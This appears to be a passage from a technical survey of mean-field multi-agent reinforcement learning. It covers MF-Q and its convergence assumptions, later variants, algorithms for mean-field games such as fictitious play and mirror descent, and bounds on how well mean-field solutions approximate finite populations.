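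Some games satisfy both assumptions. Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, study agents on a network that play the same matrix game with each neighbour and receive the average payoff. This payoff is linear in the number of neighbours taking each action. As a further approximation, their model replaces an agent's actual neighbours with the population average. In simulations on four kinds of network, the resulting error generally fell as the population and the number of neighbours grew.

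Using a neural network also loosens the pairwise assumption, because the network can learn a nonlinear function of the mean action. For example, if an agent can survive one attacker but not three, a sum of pairwise terms cannot represent the danger, but a function of the share of neighbours attacking can, as long as the agent knows how many neighbours it has.

Treating neighbours as interchangeable is a more serious limitation. Suppose an agent has a near enemy that can hit it and a far one that cannot. Each round, exactly one of them attacks, with equal probability. The agent's reward for holding its ground is −10 if the near enemy attacks and 2 if the far one does, while its reward for retreating is 0. The mean action is 50% attack in both cases, so the agent values holding its ground at −4 and always retreats. If it knew which enemy was attacking, it could hold its ground only when the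 far one attacked and average a reward of 1 per round.

*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. An agent points up or down. It gets 2 for matching both neighbours in one pair and −2 for matching both neighbours in another. When the pairs point in opposite directions, half the neighbours point up, so the mean action does not show which direction is better.

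### MF-Q and MF-AC

Mean-field Q-learning, or MF-Q, adds the mean action to the Q-table. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from the Boltzmann policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)/T}$. Here $T$ is the temperature and $\bar a_i$ is the neighbours' mean action from the previous step.
2. It observes its neighbours' new actions, recomputes $\bar a_i$, and receives its reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'$.
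3. It updates its value estimate:
$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma v_i(s')\big],$$
$$v_i(s')=\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s',\bar a_i)\,Q_i(s',b,\bar a_i).$$

The policies depend on the mean actions, which themselves depend on the policies. Using the previous mean action avoids a circular definition, but it can make agents slow to react to each other, as *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out.

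Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a three-by-three grid that wraps around at the edges. Each agent points up or down, and its reward is the number of its four neighbours pointing the same way, minus 2. If an agent and all its neighbours point down, its reward is 2. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agent's estimate of the value of pointing down then rises from 0.82 to about 0.94, and it approaches 2 if they all keep pointing down.

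For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table and learns from a replay buffer that also stores the mean actions. Mean-field actor-critic, or MF-AC, uses the same kind of critic but trains a separate policy network along

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i).$$

Neither method trains independent learners, because the agents need to know what their neighbours did.

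### The convergence proof

Yang and colleagues prove that the values in MF-Q converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, but their proof takes its main assumption from an older method. Nash Q-learning, which Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed for general-sum games, estimates every agent's value for every joint action. In each state, these estimates form a matrix game called the stage game. The update uses the agents' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the next state's stage game:

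$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma\,\text{Nash}_i(s')\big].$$

A stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the proof needs an assumption that makes the choice irrelevant. Every stage game that comes up in training must have an equilibrium of one of two kinds:

- At a global optimum, every agent gets its highest possible payoff.
- At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating alone, and no agent loses if the others deviate.

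All global optima of a game give the same payoffs, and so do all saddle points. A 1998 proof had a gap. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample and stronger assumptions that close the gap.

This condition is restrictive. Common-payoff games and two-player zero-sum games satisfy it, and so does the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains if the other agent switches to cooperating. Chicken fails it because no outcome gives both drivers their highest payoff of 7, and in each of its three equilibria at least one driver would lose if the other changed its action. The game in which two friends choose between the opera and the football fails for the same reason. The condition also applies to the agents' intermediate estimates, so it is hard to check before training.

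Another problem with MF-Q is that its agents only respond to their neighbours' recent actions and never solve the stage game. So in the climbing game, they can settle at the equilibrium worth 7 even though the global optimum is worth 11.

To connect the two methods, Yang and colleagues argue that the loop between policies and mean actions has a unique outcome. With two actions, their calculation requires a temperature above $K/2$, where $K$ measures how strongly the values respond to changes in actions. But the convergence theorem also assumes that the temperature falls to zero, so that the agents eventually choose their best actions.

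The grid game shows the conflict. If a fraction $p$ of the neighbours point up, pointing up is worth $4p-2$ and pointing down is worth $2-4p$, so $K$ is 4 and the temperature must be above 2. If agents respond to the expected mean action, the only outcome at such temperatures is that each points up or down at random, and the average reward is 0. At a temperature of 1, there are two stable outcomes, with about 98% of the agents pointing up or about 98% pointing down. Both give an average reward of about 1.8, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start.

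Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stage-game condition is strong but say it does not seem necessary in practice. They cite Hu and Wellman, who tested Nash Q-learning on two grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning still converged consistently in the first game, so the condition is not always necessary, but this doesn't guarantee convergence in other games. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which uses MF-Q to collect training data, says that MF-Q converges to a Nash equilibrium "under mild conditions", which understates how much the proof assumes.

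### The experiments of 2018

The first experiment was a coordination task called the Gaussian squeeze. Each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with independent Q-learning, two versions of Q-learning that favour actions which have often produced good rewards, and a variant of MADDPG. With 100 agents, all six methods did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the mean-field methods learned to allocate the total effectively, while the other four failed to learn.

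The test with 100 agents was easy because the best total is about 445, and agents choosing at random produce an average total of 450. With 1,000 agents, random choices add up to about 4,500, which earns almost no reward. Results in the larger tests therefore depend on whether the agents ever try low enough numbers, as well as on how they represent one another. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to noise from the other agents' exploration.

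The second experiment used the Ising model, a physical model of magnetism in which neighbouring particles tend to align. Each of the 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid chose up or down and received more reward when it matched its neighbours. MF-Q closely reproduced the degree of alignment that a standard physics simulation gave at different temperatures, including the breakdown of order at a temperature of about 1.2. Yang and colleagues say this is the first time reinforcement learning has solved the Ising model without a model of the environment. But the rewards are pairwise and treat all neighbours alike, so the mean action loses no information here and the experiment tests only the learning procedure, not the approximation.

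The third experiment was a battle between two armies of 64 agents in the simulator MAgent. Each method trained against itself for 2,000 rounds and then fought the others. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic method. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more there than the mean action did. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. MADDPG was not in this comparison because its critic cannot handle a changing number of agents.

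### Several types of agent

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues gave each type of neighbour its own mean action, so the critic estimates $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_1,\dots,\bar a_m)$ for $m$ types. In the example with two pairs of neighbours, two types are enough for the agent to tell which direction is better. With one type per neighbour, the critic again takes every action as a separate input and needs as much computation as it did without averaging. If the types are unknown, the method groups agents by their recent actions.

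In a battle between four teams of 72 agents, the multi-type version won 60% of 1,000 games against MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. Each method always controlled the same team, and the teams had slightly different rewards, so part of this advantage may come from the assignment. In a predator-prey game with unknown types, the methods rotated between teams, and the multi-type version still won most often, but by a smaller margin. MF-AC was again weak, and in the four-team battle it never reached a positive total reward in training.

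Fixed types may not suit agents whose roles change, so *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) regroups agents during play. It combines the mean action of an agent's own group with a weighted average from the other groups. In *Decentralized Mean Field Games*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2022) went further by dropping the assumption that all agents learn the same policy.

### Neighbours an agent cannot see

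When agents see only part of the map, they have to estimate the mean action. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2020) had each agent keep a probability distribution over possible mean actions. The agent starts with a small count for each action and adds the actions it observes. If it starts with one count each for moving and attacking, and then sees three neighbours move and one attack, its expected mean action is 67% move instead of the observed 75%. The agent estimates the mean action by averaging random draws from this distribution, which also adds some exploration. In one of their two settings, they proved that the estimated values stay close to those of a Nash equilibrium, though the proof again relies on the stage-game condition.

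A better estimate of the average still treats all visible neighbours alike. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023) give an example in which most of an agent's visible teammates move down, but the agent should move up to help surround the enemy. Their method uses a neural network to select the neighbours that matter and averages only those neighbours' actions. It outperformed MF-Q, MF-AC and the sampling method in three games with 50 or 60 agents. Their proof that the selected average is close to the true one uses a bound for random samples, but the network does not select neighbours at random.

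Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, found that small deliberate changes to the observed state can also greatly reduce the rewards of MF-AC teams. They made the policies more robust by penalising changes of action in response to these disturbances.

### Weighting neighbours by their influence

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to neighbours whose actions would change the agent's own policy. For each neighbour, the agent asks how its policy would change if the mean action were replaced by that neighbour's action alone:

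$$c_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,\bar a),\ \pi_i(\cdot\mid s,a_k)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{c_k+\epsilon}{\sum_l(c_l+\epsilon)}.$$

The weighted mean action is $\sum_k w_ka_k$. A very large $\epsilon$ makes the weights equal, which gives MF-Q again.

The formula gives two neighbours the same weight whenever they take the same action, so the weighted mean is still the same whether the near or the far enemy attacks. The formula can only make rare but important actions count for more.

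This was still useful in battles of 64 against 64. MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, as it had in 2018. A version that weights neighbours by learned attention scores beat MF-Q, and causal weighting beat both. Random weights did worse than equal ones, so the improvement did not come from added randomness.

Ma and colleagues also tested agents trained in armies of 64 in larger armies, against MF-Q agents trained at the larger size. The causal method won nearly all battles with 100 agents a side and 32% with 400. MF-Q agents trained in armies of 64 did worst, so a critic whose input size stays the same may still need retraining for larger groups.

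These later studies support the original finding that MF-Q beats independent Q-learning in large battles. But each came from researchers proposing a competing method, and most of the tests used MAgent. The researchers compared methods by rewards, win rates or ratings, none of which measures exploitability.

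## Mean-field games and the algorithms that solve them

A mean-field game is the limit of a game as the number of agents grows to infinity, whereas agents that respond to their neighbours' mean action still play a game with finitely many agents. All agents in a mean-field game have the same reward function and transition rules, and they affect one another only through the population's distribution over states, and sometimes over actions. A single agent is too small to change this distribution, so it can treat the population as part of its environment.

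Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, credit the idea of mean-field games to two groups working in the mid-2000s: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. Early methods solved differential equations for the population and the value function, which requires a full model and becomes impractical when states have many dimensions. Reinforcement learning can avoid both problems.

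### Two conditions for an equilibrium

Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the population in state $s$. Rewards $r(s,a,\mu)$ and transitions $P(s'\mid s,a,\mu)$ may both depend on it. In the stationary form of the game, individual agents keep moving but the distribution stays the same. If $J(\pi;\mu)$ is the expected discounted reward of an agent that uses policy $\pi$ in population $\mu$, the pair $(\pi,\mu)$ is an equilibrium when it meets two conditions:

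1. The policy is optimal against the population: $J(\pi;\mu)\ge J(\pi';\mu)$ for every policy $\pi'$.
2. The population is the one the policy produces:
$$\mu(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu).$$

In the finite-horizon form, the population starts from a given distribution $\mu_0$ and changes over time, like a crowd leaving a stadium. The policy then depends on the time step and must be optimal against the whole sequence $\mu_0,\dots,\mu_T$. The population must follow

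$$\mu_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P_t(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

Finding an optimal policy for a fixed population means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, and calculating the population that a fixed policy produces takes simple arithmetic. The difficulty is finding a policy that is optimal for the population it produces. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) proves that finite-horizon games with finitely many states and actions have at least one such equilibrium if rewards and transitions change continuously with the population. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as Fink's did for Markov games.

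Exploitability needs only one agent's gain, because all agents are alike. If $\mu^\pi$ is the population in which everyone uses $\pi$, it is

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\mu^\pi)-J(\pi;\mu^\pi).$$

The population stays at $\mu^\pi$ when the single agent deviates.

### A crowd choosing between two places

Suppose a large crowd chooses once between two places. If a share $m$ goes to place A, A gives a payoff of $1-m$ and B gives $0.6-(1-m)$, so each place becomes less attractive as it fills up. The only equilibrium is at $m=0.7$, where both places give a payoff of 0.3. The crowd reaches it if every agent chooses A with probability 0.7.

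A planner who controls the whole crowd would choose differently. The average payoff is

$$m(1-m)+(1-m)(m-0.4)=-2m^2+2.4m-0.4,$$

which is highest at $m=0.6$, where it is 0.32. Starting from the equilibrium, moving a few agents from A to B costs those agents almost nothing. It slightly helps the 70% at A and slightly hurts the 30% at B, so the crowd gains overall. But at $m=0.6$, A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.2, so every agent at B would rather switch.

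Finding the planner's solution is called mean-field control. In a mean-field game, one agent can change its policy without changing the population, whereas in mean-field control all agents change policy together, so the population changes too. Algorithms for the two problems can look alike but converge to different answers, in this case 0.6 and 0.7.

### Fixed-point iteration

The simplest algorithm for a mean-field game repeats two steps:

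1. Compute a best response to the current population.
2. Replace the population with the one that results when everyone uses that best response.

In the two-place game, this procedure never converges. If half the crowd is at A, the reward is higher at A, so everyone goes there. The reward is then 0 at A and 0.6 at B, so everyone goes to B. The reward then becomes −0.4 at B and 1 at A, so everyone returns to A, and $m$ keeps jumping between 0 and 1.

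The iteration converges if it is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two populations by at least a fixed proportion. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and the error falls geometrically. However, *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition excludes nearly all interesting games with finitely many states and actions. If the best response is always unique, it is deterministic, since an agent that mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the best response can change only by jumping from one to another. If it varies continuously with the population, it must therefore be the same for every population.

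Their example of a contractive game has two states. Switching between them carries a penalty of $C$, and crowding reduces the reward by at most $\alpha$ per step. If $C>\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, agents should stay where they are, however crowded it is. For $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the switching penalty would have to exceed 10.

Contraction is sufficient for fixed-point iteration to converge, but not necessary. The iteration also stops at an equilibrium whenever a best response remains optimal against the population it produces. This can happen only if the game has a deterministic equilibrium policy, which the two-place game lacks.

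Damping the updates makes the jumps smaller. If the population moves only a tenth of the way towards the best response each time, $m$ ends up moving between about 0.63 and 0.73. It still cannot settle, because each best response sends everyone to the same place.

### Fictitious play and monotonicity

Fictitious play uses smaller and smaller updates. In round $k$, it does the following:

1. It computes a best response to the average population $\bar\mu$.
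2. It computes the population $\mu_k$ that would result if everyone used this best response.
3. It updates the average to $\frac{k}{k+1}\bar\mu+\frac{1}{k+1}\mu_k$.

If everyone starts at B in the two-place game, the average share at A goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6, 0.67 and 0.71. After 100 rounds it is within 0.01 of 0.7. The latest best response still sends everyone to one place, so the algorithm must return the average.

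In games with several states, the average policy must weight each best response at each state by how many agents it brings there. For example, suppose one best response brings 90% of the population to a junction and sends them left, while another brings 10% and sends them right. In the average population, 90% of the agents at the junction turn left. If the transitions depend on the population, even this weighted policy may not reproduce the average population exactly.

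The standard guarantee for fictitious play requires Lasry–Lions monotonicity. The population must not affect the transitions, and it must affect rewards only through a term $g(s,\mu)$ that satisfies

$$\sum_s\big[g(s,\mu)-g(s,\nu)\big]\big[\mu(s)-\nu(s)\big]\le 0$$

for any two populations $\mu$ and $\nu$. Roughly, states that gain agents must become less rewarding. In the two-place game, with shares $m$ and $m'$ at A, the sum is $-2(m-m')^2$.

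If the sum is strictly negative for any two different populations, the equilibrium population is unique. If there were two equilibria, agents in each population would not gain by behaving like those in the other, which gives two inequalities. Adding them shows that the sum is at least zero, so the two populations must be the same.

As Guo and Laurière recount, Sarah Perrin and colleagues proved in 2020 that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges under monotonicity. Fictitious play also has guarantees in potential mean-field games, where the population's effect on rewards is the derivative of a single function. In these games, it works like a standard optimisation method on that function.

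Fictitious play can fail to converge without conditions such as monotonicity. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors, and each agent's reward is its average result against the others. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the game is not monotone, and fictitious play circles the equal mixture without approaching it. The game becomes monotone if a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, and its average policy then converges.

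### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent does not compute best responses. It keeps a running total $\bar Q$ of past $Q$-values and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the population that the current policy produces.
2. Compute the $Q$-values of the current policy in that population.
3. Add them to $\bar Q$, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$.
4. Set each action's probability in proportion to $e^{\bar Q(s,a)/\tau}$.

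In a one-step game this is Hedge. With $\alpha=\tau=1$ and half the crowd initially at A, the share at A rises to 0.60, then 0.65, 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69. Here the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so no averaging is needed. Existing proofs again assume monotonicity and mostly treat continuous time. The discrete algorithm also needs a small enough step size.

In the two-place game, the shares do not settle if $\alpha$ is above about 4.8. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the limit would be 0.48. Guo and Laurière found a similar sensitivity in a simulated concert room, a 15-by-15 grid where agents want to be near two spots along the bottom wall but avoid crowds. With moderate crowd aversion and no random movement, a step size of 0.1 reduced exploitability to 0.0077 after 1,000 updates, the best result of any method tested. With ten times the crowd aversion, the same step size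 left the policy highly exploitable, while a step size of 0.01 reached an exploitability of 0.66. When the agents' movements were also partly random, fictitious play did best, at 0.17, and it has no step size to tune.

In a mean-field game, the computation needed for each update does not depend on the population's size. In a traffic game with 50 drivers, Guo and Laurière found that 20 updates of counterfactual regret minimisation took about 120 seconds, while 20 updates of mirror descent on the mean-field version took 0.076 seconds. They did not check whether the two methods reached the same accuracy.

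### Entropy regularisation and its bias

Another way to smooth fixed-point iteration is to replace the best response with Tan's exponential rule, also called softmax, applied with temperature $\tau$ to the optimal $Q$-values against the current population. In a one-step game, this is the best response of an agent that receives an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. The smoothed response changes gradually with the population, so the iteration can be a contraction, but it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the bonus rather than the original game.

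The two-place game has the same form as an example that Guo and Laurière analyse. If the population moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the softmax response in each round, their condition for convergence is

$$\alpha<\frac{2}{1+1/(2\tau)}.$$

| Temperature $\tau$ | Share at A | Exploitability | Limit on $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
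| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

A lower temperature gives a more accurate answer but requires smaller steps. At $\tau=0.5$, the answer is close to the planner's 0.6 only by coincidence. Online mirror descent also uses softmax, but its running total keeps growing as long as one action is better than another, which removes the bias caused by the temperature.

Damping does not help if agents prefer crowds. Suppose the reward is $m$ at A and $1-m$ at B. An even split is an equilibrium, but if $\tau$ is below 0.5, the damped iteration moves away from it at any step size. Most agents then end up in one place, and which place depends on the starting point.

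Another approach avoids these conditions by minimising an objective that measures how far a candidate is from meeting the two requirements of an equilibrium. The objective is zero exactly at an equilibrium. It is generally not convex, so the search can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium, but if rewards and transitions are smooth enough, gradient descent converges when it starts near one. Starting from different points can therefore lead to different equilibria. Guo and Laurière compared this method, which Guo helped to develop, with others, including fictitious play and mirror descent, in an epidemic game with 50 time steps. They report that it was the only one to reduce exploitability below 1% of its initial value in the allotted time.

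### Deep learning and continuous spaces

When there are too many states for a table, neural networks can store the policies and values. Fictitious play can use the same pair of networks as neural fictitious self-play. Mirror descent would need the sum of many $Q$-networks, but a single network is enough. Let $\pi_{k-1}$ be the policy based on the sum of all earlier $Q$-values. Then

$$Q_k+\tau\log\pi_{k-1}=Q_k+\sum_{i<k}Q_i+c,$$

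where $c$ is the same for every action in a state and so has no effect on the softmax probabilities. The network can therefore learn the left-hand side directly, using only the latest $Q$-values and the previous policy.

Actor-critic methods can compute the best responses, and some solve mean-field games directly. Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, note that earlier actor-critic work on populations that change over time covered only linear-quadratic games, in which the optimal policies are deterministic and linear. Their own method, DEDA-FP, handles general rewards and transitions with continuous states and actions. Each round of fictitious play has three steps:

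1. An actor-critic algorithm, either PPO or soft actor-critic, learns a best response to the current population.
2. A policy network learns to imitate the average of all best responses so far, from recorded times, states and actions.
3. A third network, called a normalising flow, learns the population that the average policy produces at each time.

A normalising flow turns simple random noise into samples from a complicated distribution through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the flow can also compute the population density at any point, which an agent needs if its reward depends on how crowded its exact location is. A sample of simulated agents does not give this density directly, because two agents almost never occupy the same point in a continuous space. Other methods blur the sample to estimate the density, but this changes the game slightly.

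In tests on a beach game, a linear-quadratic game and a game with four connected rooms, DEDA-FP reached about the same exploitability as two simpler versions without the flow. In the four-room game, it generated 5,000 trajectories more than ten times faster than they did. The exploitability figures are approximate because they rely on learned best responses.

The paper also bounds exploitability in terms of the three networks' errors, but the bound multiplies each round's best-response error by the round number before averaging. If this error stays at 0.01, its contribution grows to about 0.5 after 100 rounds. The bound therefore guarantees convergence only if the best-response error shrinks faster than the number of rounds grows. Even with perfect networks, the method would fail in games where fictitious play cycles.

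### Policies that depend on the population

In an ordinary finite-horizon equilibrium, a policy needs only the time and the agent's own state as inputs. The starting distribution is known and individual randomness averages out, so agents can predict the population distribution at every step. They can't do this if the starting distribution is unknown or if common noise (random events that affect all agents) changes how the population evolves.

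*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) trains policies that take the population distribution as an additional input. A policy that is in equilibrium from every starting distribution is called a master policy. The method uses the single-network version of mirror descent and mixes experience from several starting distributions. Because the network contains the sum of past $Q$-values, the agent can discard its replay buffer after each iteration.

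The table gives exploitability on test distributions after 200 iterations. "Basic" policies do not observe the population.

| Game | Fictitious play, basic | Mirror descent, basic | Fictitious play, with population | Mirror descent, with population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, first task | 135.3 | 163.4 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| Exploration, second task | 146.5 | 159.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.2 | 61.7 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
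| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 0 | 22.8 | 8.2 |

Observing the population made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm in the first three games, but it made the results worse in the linear-quadratic game, where the best policy hardly depends on the population. None of the population-aware policies was an exact master policy, since all of them remained exploitable.

To handle common noise, the policy also observes all shared events so far. In one test, a beach bar might close halfway through the game, after which crowding no longer mattered. In another, waves pushed the whole population to one side. The policies adapted to these events, but Wu and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

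### Bench-MFG

Researchers had mostly tested these algorithms on a few games of their own choosing. *Bench-MFG*, a suite of stationary games released in 2026, compares eight algorithms on games with different structures:

| Class | Property | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | The population has no effect | Walking towards better-paid cells |
| Contractive | The best response never changes | Two states with a high switching cost |
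| Monotone | Crowding lowers rewards | A beach with one bar |
| Non-monotone | Crowding raises rewards | A beach with two bars |
| Potential | Rewards are derivatives of one function | Exploring four rooms |
| Cyclic | Rewards favour states in a circle | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Coupled dynamics | The population affects transitions | An epidemic, and a crowd that blocks movement |

Besides fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and mirror descent, the suite includes several forms of policy iteration, which improve the current policy by one step each round instead of computing a full best response. A new method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps 200 candidate policies and moves each one towards the least exploitable policies found so far.

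Mirror descent often reached low exploitability on these handcrafted games, especially rock-paper-scissors. However, it was very sensitive to its settings, and the comparison used the settings that gave each algorithm the lowest final exploitability over four seeds. Algorithms with low exploitability could still reach different solutions. On the beach with two bars, mirror descent gathered the crowd at one bar and the particle swarm gathered it at the other.

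To test the algorithms more widely, Magnino, Shen and colleagues generated random games. Each game starts with random transitions and rewards, and the population then changes each of these, either by adding a random term ("added" in the table) or by scaling the original values ("scaled"). The table shows mean exploitability over ten games of each type. The labels give the effect on transitions first, then the effect on rewards. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

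| Algorithm | 5 states, added/scaled | 5 states, scaled/scaled | 25 states, added/added | 25 states, scaled/added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped fixed point | 1.45 | 0.04 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.04 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
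| Softmax policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

The population affects the transitions in all these games, so fictitious play's guarantee does not apply, but it still did well. It had the lowest exploitability in one group of small games and the second lowest in the other, and came close to an equilibrium in the larger games. But in the first column, its standard deviation of 1.65 is far above its mean of 0.62, so it must have done badly in at least one of the ten games.

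Mirror descent was among the weakest methods in every column, while plain fixed-point iteration nearly solved the larger games. Fixed-point iteration returns a deterministic policy, so these games must have deterministic policies that are almost in equilibrium. This may partly explain why mirror descent and softmax policy iteration did poorly, since both give every action some probability. The random games may therefore favour simple methods, and a game like the two-place example, where agents must randomise, would reverse the ranking.

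The particle swarm did well with 5 states but was the worst method with 25, where a policy has 250 action probabilities instead of 25. In games with up to 400 states, fixed-point iteration, fictitious play and most forms of policy iteration had a mean exploitability below 0.02, while the particle swarm's was above 5. Magnino, Shen and colleagues recommend always trying plain fixed-point iteration first, because a more sophisticated method may not be needed.

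In nearly all these tests, the algorithms were given the exact rewards and transition probabilities and calculated best responses, $Q$-values and populations without sampling. The concert-room results also come from exact calculations. The exception was the beach with a single bar, where PPO and a deep Q-network learned the best responses within fictitious play. Both reached about the same final exploitability as exact calculation, though they varied more along the way. The rankings therefore show which updates approach an equilibrium when every step is accurate, but could differ for agents that must learn from samples.

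## How well a mean-field solution fits a finite game

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is close to an equilibrium of the game with $N$ agents. The test is how much one agent could gain by switching to another policy while the rest keep the mean-field policy. The usual result is that this gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but in some games it hardly shrinks at all as $N$ grows.

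### The square-root rule

In the two-place game from the previous section, every agent chooses place A with probability 0.7 at equilibrium. With $N$ agents, the share at A varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/N}$, which is 0.046 for 100 agents and 0.0046 for 10,000.

These fluctuations matter little here because the payoffs are linear in the share, so the gains and losses they cause average out. The remaining error comes from an agent's own effect on crowding. An agent expects $0.3-0.3/N$ at A and $0.3-0.7/N$ at B, so it could gain $0.12/N$ by always choosing A, or 0.0012 with 100 agents.

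Now suppose that agents at A also have to queue when its share exceeds 0.7, with a penalty equal to the excess. Nobody queues in an infinite population, so the equilibrium stays the same. In a finite population, the share exceeds 0.7 about half the time, and a lower share at other times does not offset the penalty. An agent could therefore gain about 0.011 by always choosing B when there are 100 agents, and about 0.0013 when there are 10,000. The gain falls roughly tenfold when the number of agents grows a hundredfold, as the square-root rule predicts.

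The general argument compares returns in the two games. If replacing the random population by its mean-field limit changes any policy's return by at most $e_N$, a single agent's gain in the finite game is at most

$$\mathcal E(\pi)+2e_N,$$

where $\mathcal E(\pi)$ is the exploitability in the mean-field game. The figures in the previous section measure only the first term.

For $e_N$ to be small, the agents must be alike and affect one another only through their distribution, as in any mean-field game. Small changes in this distribution must also have small effects. Guo and Laurière prove that the gain from deviating tends to zero if rewards are continuous in the distribution and the population does not affect the transitions. Their result covers deviations to policies that depend only on the time and the agent's own state, and it gives no rate. The gain can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$,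 as in the original two-place game. In the finance model of *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), the error in the population's path is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ players, but the gain from deviating is of order $1/n$.

However, equilibria of finite games need not approach a mean-field equilibrium as the population grows. For example, a finite group can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish any defector. In an infinite population, one defector does not change the distribution, so agents that observe only the distribution would not notice.

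### How errors build up over time

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, derived explicit bounds for games with several steps. Their key quantity is $L$, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two populations that follow the same policy. The distance is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the two populations' shares in that state, so it is at most 2.

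Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds new sampling noise of at most $1.25\,S/\sqrt N$, where $S$ is the number of states. After $h$ steps, the expected error is therefore at most

$$\big(1+L+\dots+L^h\big)\,\frac{1.25\,S}{\sqrt N}.$$

With six states and a million agents, each step adds at most 0.0075 of new error. If $L=0.9$, the total error never exceeds 0.075. If $L=1$, it can reach 0.23 after 30 steps. If $L=2$, the bound exceeds 2 after eight steps and is uninformative.

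These errors affect the rewards at every step. In a game with $H$ steps, the resulting bound on an agent's gain is of order

$$\frac{H^2(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N},$$

or $H^3/\sqrt N$ if $L=1$. When the population does not affect the transitions, $L$ is at most 1, so the bound grows only polynomially with $H$. Even then it can require many agents. With 30 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it takes 81 million agents to bring the bound down to 3, a tenth of the highest possible total, ignoring constants.

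Other bounds avoid exponential growth by assuming that the population's influence is weak. *Mean-Field Diffuser* assumes that the strength of this influence multiplied by the horizon stays below a constant, so longer games must have weaker interactions. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) studies games in which only some agents act at each step. It bounds the gain by $C/\sqrt N$ for some constant $C$, but the bound does not apply when the population affects the transitions too strongly.

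### A game in which the mean-field policy fails

Exponential growth can occur. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states. Agents start in a left or a right room with equal probability, and each of two actions leads to a different waiting state on the same side. Each agent then moves to one of the rooms, and its chance of going left depends only on the share of agents on the left. This chance is 1/2 at an even split, and near an even split it changes about five times as fast as the share does.

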